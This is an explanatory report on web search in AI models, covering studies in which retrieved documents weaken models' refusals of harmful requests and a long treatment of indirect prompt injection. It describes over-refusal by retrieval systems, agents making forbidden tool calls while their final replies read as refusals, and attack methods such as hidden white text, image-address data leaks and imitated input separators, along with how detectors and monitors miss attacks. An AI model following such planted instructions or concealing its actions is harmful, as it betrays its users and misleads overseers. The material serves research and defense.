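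The two percentages are compatible because a response fails if even one of its statements lacks support. If 30% of statements lacked support and the failures were independent, a response with three statements would have a 66% chance of failing. The observed share of failing responses is lower, which suggests that unsupported statements cluster in certain responses.

### News

Tests on news questions mostly cover finished products with search switched on, so they can measure how often the products fail but not whether search made them better.

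*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025), a study from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, tested whether eight chatbots could identify articles from extracts. It took the extracts from 200 articles by 20 publishers, using only those for which Google listed the original article among its first three results. The chatbots were asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave both more right answers and more wrong ones than the free versions, because they declined to answer less often.

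The largest study of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 organizations in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attribution in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. An earlier study, which covered only the BBC, had found significant problems in 51% of answers. The figure for the BBC's part of the larger study was 37%, so the assistants seem to have improved within the year.

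NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audits whether chatbots repeat false stories that are circulating online. It puts ten false claims to ten chatbots, each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. The results from August 2024 and August 2025 were:

| | Corrected the claim | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer |
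|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51% | 18% | 31% |
| 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% |

The chatbots corrected more false claims in 2025 but also repeated nearly twice as many. Among responses that gave an answer, the share that corrected the claim fell from 74% to 65%. NewsGuard partly attributes the change to web search, which lets chatbots respond to breaking stories they would once have declined to discuss. The models and the false claims also changed between the two audits, so the effect of search can't be isolated from these figures.

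### Why the gains vary

Search can correct a wrong answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a model gets a share *m* of questions right from memory, search corrects a share *r* of the remaining questions, and it spoils a share *h* of the answers that were right, then

change in accuracy = (1 − m) · r − m · h

Suppose search corrects half of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If the model already knows 30% of the answers, search raises its accuracy by 33.5 percentage points. If it knows 90%, the gain is only half a point. The same search tool can therefore improve accuracy greatly on obscure questions and barely at all on common ones. In the 90% case, if the tool were slightly worse or the model knew slightly more, search would lower accuracy, as it did for GPT-4 on the medical exams.

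Small models usually gain more from search because they can store fewer facts. Ponkshe and colleagues compared their 400-million-parameter model, trained to search from the start, with SmolLM3-3B, an open model several times its size whose first stage of training used about 6,700 times as much computation. The small model with search did better on average across eight sets of factual questions than the larger model without it. The FACTS scores fit this pattern, with GPT-5 mini 40 points behind GPT-5 on the memory test but only 10 behind on the search test.

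As models learn more, search has less to add on any fixed set of questions. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual answers from memory, Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%. But knowing more doesn't help with events that happen after training ends. When Kale asked about facts that had changed since then, models that didn't search got every question wrong. A test made of old questions will therefore show search helping less over time, even if it remains essential for the news.

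Search helps less with analytical questions. Ceron and colleagues contrast "What is financial aid?" with a question about which country offers the best aid. A model can find the answer to the first on a page, but the answer to the second depends on who is asking and how much weight they give to tuition, living costs and the chance of getting a grant.

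## Testing whether retrieval weakens refusals of harmful requests

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. They do most of this training and testing without any documents in the model's input. Since 2025, several studies have found that a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when relevant documents are added to its input. This happens with ordinary pages nobody has tampered with, so it is a separate problem from hidden instructions and poisoned documents.

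### Safe documents, unsafe answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions from existing safety tests. Each model answered from memory, then answered again with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and they covered all 16 risk categories instead of 7.

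The obvious suspicion is that the paragraphs contained dangerous information. To check, the researchers had two models label them, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models objected to at least one paragraph. By this standard 94.7% of the sets were safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of questions with safe sets and 31.5% with unsafe ones, which together make up its overall rate:

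0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

The first term accounts for about four fifths of the total, so removing every unsafe paragraph would have helped only slightly. Other models varied widely:

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
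| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Gemma-7B looked safe here mainly because it was bad at using documents. When given harmless questions and paragraphs that contained the answers, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it misclassified the paragraphs as irrelevant.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came with safe documents. Sometimes the model had repurposed harmless information, as when it turned a paragraph about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, it added details from memory despite instructions to use only the documents. Even one paragraph could noticeably change a model's behavior, and adding more tended to make that behavior worse.

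The 16 categories behind these percentages include some fairly mild offenses, such as giving tailored financial advice and practicing law without a license. An and colleagues acknowledge that a legal question may be appropriate if the document database consists of statutes.

### Agents that choose their own searches

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents that decide whether to search Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% without search, 85% with Wikipedia and 85% to 89% with two web agents. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 55% with one of the web agents.

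Yu and colleagues also compared the agents with "uncensored" models, whose ability to refuse has been deliberately removed. They conclude that agents built on ordinary models often behave less safely than uncensored ones. That is true of several results on social bias, but on both sets of harmful requests every agent refused more often than the uncensored version of the same model, though sometimes by only about a percentage point.

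The researchers improved one agent's search so that its top five results contained 49.7% of the relevant documents instead of 16.8%, but its refusals did not return to their original level. The documents may not explain the whole drop in refusals, because the agent software also includes instructions for the model to search and summarize.

Training an agent to search well can weaken refusals further. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to the requests in StrongREJECT, a standard safety test. The rate was 14.3% for the model alone and 27.3% when it ran as a search agent. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to ordinary questions, the agent's rate rose to 36.3%. The trained agent searched more often, and more of its queries were unsafe. Qwen2.5-14B, however, gave slightly fewer harmful answers as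 an agent (7.9%) than alone (8.8%).

### Separating the answer from the topic

In all these experiments a search engine chose the documents, so the researchers did not control whether the text contained the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves. They used 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer and tested five open models under four conditions:

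- **No documents.** The model answers from memory.
- **Answer present.** One of the documents contains the answer.
- **Same topic.** The documents are about the subject, but the one with the answer is missing. For a question about attacking armored vehicles, they include an article on blast walls.
- **Random.** The documents are harmless and unrelated, such as an article on arboretums.

The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer to a harmful question, so lower is better.

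| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure only accuracy. An accurate answer might just describe a historical event, and an inaccurate one might still be dangerous, so the researchers used three safety models to assess harm separately. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of these models classified it that way. The rates of unsafe answers were lower than the accuracy figures, but every tested model again produced them most often with the correct answer present and least often with random documents.

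Documents on the same topic had little effect on judged harm for most of the models. Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Phi was slightly less safe, and Qwen was clearly less safe. Without documents, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. With related documents, it wrote that they did not contain the answer and then supplied one from memory.

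This effect is weaker than the one An and colleagues found with safe documents, possibly because a paragraph can pass as safe and still contain a fact that helps answer a harmful question, as with the GPS trackers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left the document containing the answer out of their same-topic condition, which would exclude many such cases.

The low figures for random documents also overstate how safe the models were. Many of the refusals were only statements that the documents lacked the information, and a model that refuses for this reason may well answer when a later search retrieves it.

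The measured rate of harmful answers depends on which model judges them. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud, while WildGuard flagged 16.2% of the same answers. The judges generally agreed on which conditions were worse, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates.

### Pages that warn against the act

A page does not have to support a harmful request to make a model more likely to comply. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, which ranged from warnings against the act to material that directly enables it. Their testing framework, AgentREVEAL, controls both the page and the way it reaches the model. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 for a full refusal to 5 for full compliance. The averages for eight open models, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, were:

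| How the model received the page | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Model fetches the page and answers in one step | 2.66 |
| Model fetches the page first, then receives the harmful request | 2.44 |

In the one-step condition, pages that enabled the act produced an average score of 2.91. Pages that opposed it, such as safety warnings and fact-checks, produced 2.25, which is 0.45 points above the score with no page. That is a 25% rise, though the percentage is a little arbitrary because the scale starts at 1. The rise appeared in seven of the eight models and was statistically clear in five. Unrelated pages averaged 1.72 and did not raise the score.

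In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat without a retrieved page. After fetching an emergency guide on evacuating a building and reporting a threat, it wrote a detailed threat in the first person and added a note that such threats are illegal.

The averages combine very different kinds of request. A quarter of the requests were for copyrighted text, and models often complied with these even without a fetched page, scoring 3.14. Fetching a page raised the score most for cybercrime, by 1.50 points.

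### Why refusals weaken

A document may weaken refusals simply by giving the model an answer it didn't have. This fits the large increases in RAG-Safety-Bench when the answer was present, but it can't explain why warnings have a similar effect. Nawal and colleagues compared harmful responses from two Qwen models with the warning pages the models had read. Between 88% and 90% of the three-word sequences in the responses did not appear in the pages, so most of the wording, and probably most of the harmful detail, came from the models' own knowledge.

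Refusals may also weaken because documents change what kind of task the model appears to face, as both An and colleagues and Yu and colleagues suggest. Safety training mostly uses requests without documents, and a request to answer from five paragraphs resembles a summarizing exercise. A longer input can't be the whole cause, because random documents made models safer in RAG-Safety-Bench.

The subject of the retrieved page seems to matter most. Nawal and colleagues measured the probability that Qwen2.5-7B would begin its response with a word typical of refusals. The probability was 83% with no page, 18% with a warning page, and 77% with an unrelated page fetched in the same way. When they replaced the warning page's words about the harmful subject but kept the warnings, the probability rose back to 65%. The effect had already occurred with all 50 requests in this test, so the figures help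 explain it but don't show how common it is.

A model may also be less likely to refuse once it has started on a task. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias. The evidence for it is a 0.22-point gap between fetching and answering in one step and doing the two separately, which is about a quarter of the total rise from 1.80 to 2.66. Some of the gap may come from the extra turn in the conversation. When the researchers added an unrelated, harmless exchange before the one-step request, it produced about 35% of the improvement that came from separating the steps.

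Tool use appears to change how readily models refuse harmful requests. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests as conversation and as tasks for tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in conversation. When it was shown a list of tools but told to reply in words, it refused 40% to 55%, depending on the instructions. When it was told to use the tools, it refused 10%.

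The researchers could still read from the models' internal activity whether a request was harmful, but with tools available, that signal had to be much stronger before the models refused. The researchers did not test retrieved documents, so the study doesn't show that they work the same way.

### Commercial and larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because sending them the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. The few results for commercial models vary. In the study by An and colleagues, documents made GPT-4o considerably less safe but hardly changed the safety of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

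Nawal and colleagues repeated parts of their experiment on six widely used models. Warning pages raised the harm score of all six, but only by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. The rise was 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fetching the page separately made five of the models safer but raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 0.37.

Related tests have examined tool calls by newer models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools with access to sensitive data. Many of the requests used known tricks for getting around refusals. Even with extra safety instructions, models attempted a forbidden call and then refused in their final reply in 219 runs, so a reader who saw only the reply would have judged the model safe. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) also found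 a difference between replies and tool calls. It took requests that five open models had refused in chat and repeated them with tools available. Between 11% and 54% then led to an unsafe call, depending on the model.

None of the four main studies of retrieval tested the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown. It is also unclear how much harm the answers these studies measured would do. A model that repeats a Wikipedia article adds little to what a search engine offers. The concern is greater when the model adds its own knowledge or organizes scattered facts into a plan. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) finds that research agents produce more detailed and dangerous reports than language models working alone.

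### Remedies and needless refusals

Telling an agent to consider safety before it searches and again before it answers helps somewhat, but not reliably. In tests by Yu and colleagues, these instructions raised the refusal rate of the weakest Qwen2.5-3B agent from 55% to 77%, still well below the 96% it reached without search. For GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia, the refusal rate on the same requests was lower with the instructions (76%) than without them (85%).

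Filtering retrieved documents has a basic weakness, because harmless documents can also weaken refusals. Nawal and colleagues found that the safety model Llama Guard 3 also missed many harmful ones, flagging only 39.4% of pages that directly enabled a harmful act. Given both the request and the page, it flagged 86.1% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. But this success depended mostly on the request, since it flagged only 35.0% when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarize the page.

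The same safety model worked better as a filter on finished answers. When models fetched a page and answered in one step, the filter reduced the share of responses scoring 3 or more from 47.1% to 5.1%. But it also blocked 21% to 25% of acceptable responses.

Zhan and colleagues instead trained the agent itself to search safely. They mixed ordinary questions, which earned a reward for correct answers, with harmful requests, which had their own reward. Leaving out a penalty for bad formatting, the reward for a harmful request was

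reward = 0.5 · [answer score + 0.01 · Σ 0.9^(t−1) · query score(t)]

Here *t* indexes the agent's searches. An unsafe answer scores −1.5, and a safe one scores from 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it is. A safe query scores 1, and an unsafe query scores −3.5. The weight on queries is tiny, but the training program assigns that part of the reward at the end of each query, so the agent gets direct feedback on its searches.

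The 7-billion-parameter agent rewarded only for correct answers gave harmful responses to 36.3% of the StrongREJECT requests. An agent built on the same model but trained with the combined reward gave them to 0.2%, and both agents answered 54.9% of one set of trivia questions correctly. Filters that blocked unsafe queries lowered the first agent's rate only to 31.1%, and filters that removed unsafe documents lowered it only to 35.2%.

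Much of the improvement may come from searching less. The agent rewarded only for correct answers searched on 68.6% of the StrongREJECT requests, while the agent with the combined reward searched on 4.9%. The method worked less well on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter agent, which still gave harmful answers to 15.0% of StrongREJECT requests and to 48.9% of a set designed to trick models into complying. All the tests used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so they don't show how the agents would behave on the open web.

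Making models more cautious has a drawback, because retrieval can also cause needless refusals. Suppose a doctor asks how to evaluate chest pain, and the search returns two ordinary medical passages and one about forging a medical certificate. The model may refuse this harmless question because of the third passage.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested models on questions accompanied by different mixtures of harmless and harmful passages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Needless refusals should be rarer in ordinary use, because the test deliberately includes many harmful passages.

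To reduce them, the researchers changed the model's internal activity while it was answering. They averaged the activity for harmless questions that the model had answered and for harmless questions that it had refused, and calculated the difference:

steering vector = average when answering − average when refusing

Adding a multiple of this vector at one layer makes the model more likely to answer. Needless refusals fell to 4.3% for Llama and to zero for Qwen. But the researchers chose the layer and the multiple that produced the most direct answers to harmless questions. They don't report in their main results how often the adjusted models still refused harmful questions, so the change may also have weakened the refusals that developers want to keep.

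## Protecting the model from instructions hidden in what it reads

The pages that weakened refusals in the last section's tests were mostly written without a model in mind. In an indirect prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file for another person's assistant to read. If the model follows them, it acts against its own user. Developers have made these attacks much harder since researchers first described them in 2023, but they still sometimes succeed against the best models.

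### How a page can give orders

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens. Software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved pages into one text, and the model calculates the probability of the next token from all of it:

p(next token | developer's instructions, user's request, retrieved page)

Markers in the model's input show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are tokens too, and no mechanism beyond this training forces the model to treat a retrieved page as information rather than instructions. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no separate route for data.

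*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. It compares letting a model read an untrusted page to letting a computer run a stranger's program. One target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Text hidden from the user still reached the model and changed its behavior. Attackers can also email instructions to a victim, put them in shared code, or trick someone into pasting them into a chatbot. A short instruction can make the model fetch a longer one from another site.

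Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels and email the comparison to a colleague. An attack could work like this:

1. The attacker adds instructions to a hotel's review page, in letters the same color as the background.
2. The agent opens the page. Its software extracts the text and drops the colors, so the hidden lines now look like any others.
3. The model treats the lines as part of its task and searches the user's mailbox for recent messages.
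4. It writes a tool call to send those messages to the attacker. The call is correctly formatted and uses a tool the user has approved, so the harness runs it.
5. The model writes the comparison and sends it to the colleague. The user gets the expected result and has no reason to suspect anything.

The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is. *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that one altered page can affect every agent that later reads it, with no further work by the attacker.

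### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

To steal information, an attacker needs the agent to have three things: access to private data, exposure to text the attacker can write, and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in a 2025 essay cited by *pikit* (2026), a toolkit for researching these attacks. The hotel agent has all three. If it had no access to the mailbox, the attacker would have nothing to steal. If it read only pages written by the user's employer, an outsider would find it hard to reach. If it couldn't contact anyone outside the company, the messages would stay inside.

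Removing the email tool is not enough to stop an agent from sending out private text. If the agent can open web pages, it can put the text into an address it requests, and the site's owner can then read it in the site's records. Displaying an image can leak text in the same way, because the user's browser requests the image from whatever address the model has written.

Agents can also do damage without leaking anything, for example by accidentally deleting files. An attacker can cause this kind of damage with only untrusted text and an agent that has a tool that can act. OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red to test Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in one of its offices. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-Red got Vendy to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's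 order.

### Attacks on real products

EchoLeak, a flaw the security company Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows how all three conditions can occur in one office product. An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the retriever put the email in the model's input along with confidential company documents. The model then wrote an image address containing some of the confidential text, and the employee's browser requested the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

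EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, but people have also planted instructions for their own benefit. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported finding hidden instructions for AI systems to give favorable reviews in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. Some authors had used white text or tiny letters to keep human readers from noticing. The investigation didn't measure how many reviews the instructions changed.

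Nobody has a reliable count of successful attacks in ordinary use. A careful attacker wants the agent to finish the user's task as normal, so many victims would not notice anything to report. Most of what researchers know about success rates therefore comes from tests.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The security company Gray Swan worked with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes to hold a public competition in attacking agents with instructions hidden in what they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

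The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools such as email and shopping services, worked on code, or operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, and the attacker could write one piece of text that the agent was about to read, such as a customer review or a comment in a code file. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

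An attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid this from the user. For most scenarios, a program checked the agent's tool calls and a language model judged its reply. The attack success rate is then

successful attacks / all attempts

It ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Requiring concealment lowers these figures considerably. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the other check in about 53% of those cases, which gives

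0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 8.5%

For Claude Opus 4.5, the second figure was about 24%, so its rate of harmful actions must have been around 2%, four times its published rate. If an agent sends out a user's private messages, the user is still harmed even if the agent admits it afterward.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a computer and 2.5% for coding agents. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more for safety than a model's general ability.

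The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, though these figures are rough because the sample is small. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. These results suggest that someone who beats Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, can probably beat the others too. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

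Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could read the earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess both. However, the rates are averages over all attempts, including beginners' experiments, so an expert could do better. The results also come from 2025 models, most of which ran without extended reasoning.

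*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tests a fixed set of attacks in a more realistic setting. The agents used a real computer with working email, chat, web and cryptocurrency accounts that the researchers controlled. The attacks arrived through seven routes and had five goals, such as sending out protected information or transferring money. They succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% against Kimi K2.5, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% against GLM-5 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are higher than those in the competition, which tested mostly older models, but that doesn't mean that models got worse. Beginners' failed attempts lowered the competition's rates, and its attacks had different goals.

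### What happens over fifteen attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Gray Swan has turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that estimates the chance of at least one success in 1, 10 or 15 attempts. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had that chance, whatever had happened before, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

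1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 38%

The measured figure was 20.0%, so the attempts are not independent, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible. For example, suppose each attempt has a 14% chance of working in 22% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.22 × 0.14, or about 3.1%. After 15 attempts, the attacker will have succeeded in about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios, or about 20% of all scenarios.

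The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model and date of system card | One attempt | Fifteen, if independent | Fifteen, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

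Fifteen attempts against Opus 5 were less likely to succeed than one attempt against Sol. The September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which preceded November's Fable 5.2. The attack success rate against Opus 5 more than doubled between the two cards, which seems to be mainly because Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. In September, the most resistant model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% over 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

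OpenAI's own tests and Gray Swan's benchmark rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders, so a company could choose a different model depending on which test it used. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rates over 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

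Treating repeated attacks as independent greatly overstates their chance of success over many attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks beat Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be fairly close within ten, at 38%, but more than 99% within a hundred.

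### Attackers that learn

A fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because developers can train against attacks they have seen. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, a program from Gray Swan that learns to attack by trial and error. Gray Swan trains Shade against older Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then gives it 200 attempts per scenario against the new model.

The newest version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts. These rates are far above the 1.0% and 4.8% on the benchmark, but Anthropic regards them as results of a stress test rather than a forecast. Shade practiced on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker rarely knows the exact setup and risks detection with each failed attempt.

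Another safeguard was responsible for much of Fable 5.1's result. Anthropic runs a filter that looks for dangerous requests about computer security and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In this test, the filter sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter may have sent the hardest cases to Opus 4.8, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them, but it does show that a safeguard against one danger can increase another.

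Shade did much worse against agents that operate a computer through its screen, succeeding in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a similar setting had a 17.8% chance of success. The two tests may have used different attackers, but a drop that large probably reflects real progress.

### Training models and marking untrusted text

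Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions by their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI ranked the developer's instructions above the user's and both above text from tools. They trained GPT-3.5 on examples where instructions from different ranks conflicted, and rewarded it for ignoring the lower-ranked one. The model became up to 63% more robust on their tests, including against kinds of attack that weren't in its training. It also refused some harmless requests, because it couldn't always tell whether an instruction conflicted with its task.

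OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, which it rewards for finding attacks that work. TechRepublic reports that one technique, which imitates the target model's reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In the competition, this type of attack had the highest average success rate of the 27 types that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

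Training doesn't fully protect a model from injected instructions. Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to ignore them, but participants in the competition still attacked it successfully. The number of successful attacks against it rose more steeply at one point, perhaps because participants had found a method that worked and kept using it.

Developers can also mark untrusted text throughout so that the model can recognize it, a method that Hines and colleagues (2024) developed at Microsoft and called spotlighting. The software might put a special symbol between all the words of a web page and tell the model never to obey text that contains the symbol. It can also encode the whole page, which the model then has to decode as it reads. In the researchers' tests, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks.

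Marking needs no new training, but encoding uses extra tokens and confuses weaker models. An attacker who learns which symbol the software uses can imitate it, so the software has to keep changing the symbol. The model may also follow instructions in the marked text despite the marks. In the competition, imitating the formatting that separates different parts of the input was among the most successful methods against GPT and Claude models.

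### Checking what comes in and what goes out

A detector checks each page or tool result before the model acts on it and flags text that resembles an instruction. Anthropic calls its detectors probes. With the probes on, the newest Shade attacker's success rate fell from 56.87% to 12.80% against Fable 5.1 and from 90.93% to 18.21% against Opus 5. But with 200 attempts per scenario, Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1, compared with 38 without the probes. Detectors are most useful when an attacker has few attempts or when the developer can block someone who repeatedly triggers them.

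False alarms are a problem for detectors of hidden instructions because most text is harmless. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains hidden instructions, and a detector catches 90% of those pages but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million pages, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 10,000. Less than 1% of its alarms are real, so people would soon ignore them. If the detector blocked every flagged page instead, the agent would lose about 10,000 harmless pages.

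Software can also check the tool calls a model makes. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second classifier examines each call and blocks those that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both the detector and this classifier. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If they mostly miss the same attacks, for example because those attacks look like routine office work, nearly 10% do.

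Anthropic tested auto mode on agents that use a web browser, with attacks written by professional testers. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. With auto mode on, the rates were 0.08% and 0%. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter on incoming text with a check on outgoing tool calls. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, this defense stopped every harmful action in *LivePI*, and the agent could still do its ordinary tasks.

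Perfect scores like these apply only to the attacks in the test. Even if Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successful attacks would be consistent with up to about 2.3% of situations being vulnerable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reports that many published defenses scored well against older attacks but failed against attackers who had studied the defense.

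### Separating planning from reading

All these methods try to stop the model from being fooled. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which limits what can happen when the model is fooled. CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The reader extracts information from emails and web pages but cannot call any tools.

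If a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, the planner writes a program that finds the meeting notes, has the reader extract Bob's address and the document's name, gets the document, and sends it. Instructions hidden in the notes never reach the planner, so they can't add a step to the program.

The attacker could still change the data, for instance by writing a different email address in the notes. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who is allowed to see it. Before every tool call, an ordinary program checks these records against the developer's rules. A rule might let the agent send a document only to people who already have access to it. If the address in the notes belongs to someone without access, the program blocks the email or asks the user whether to send it.

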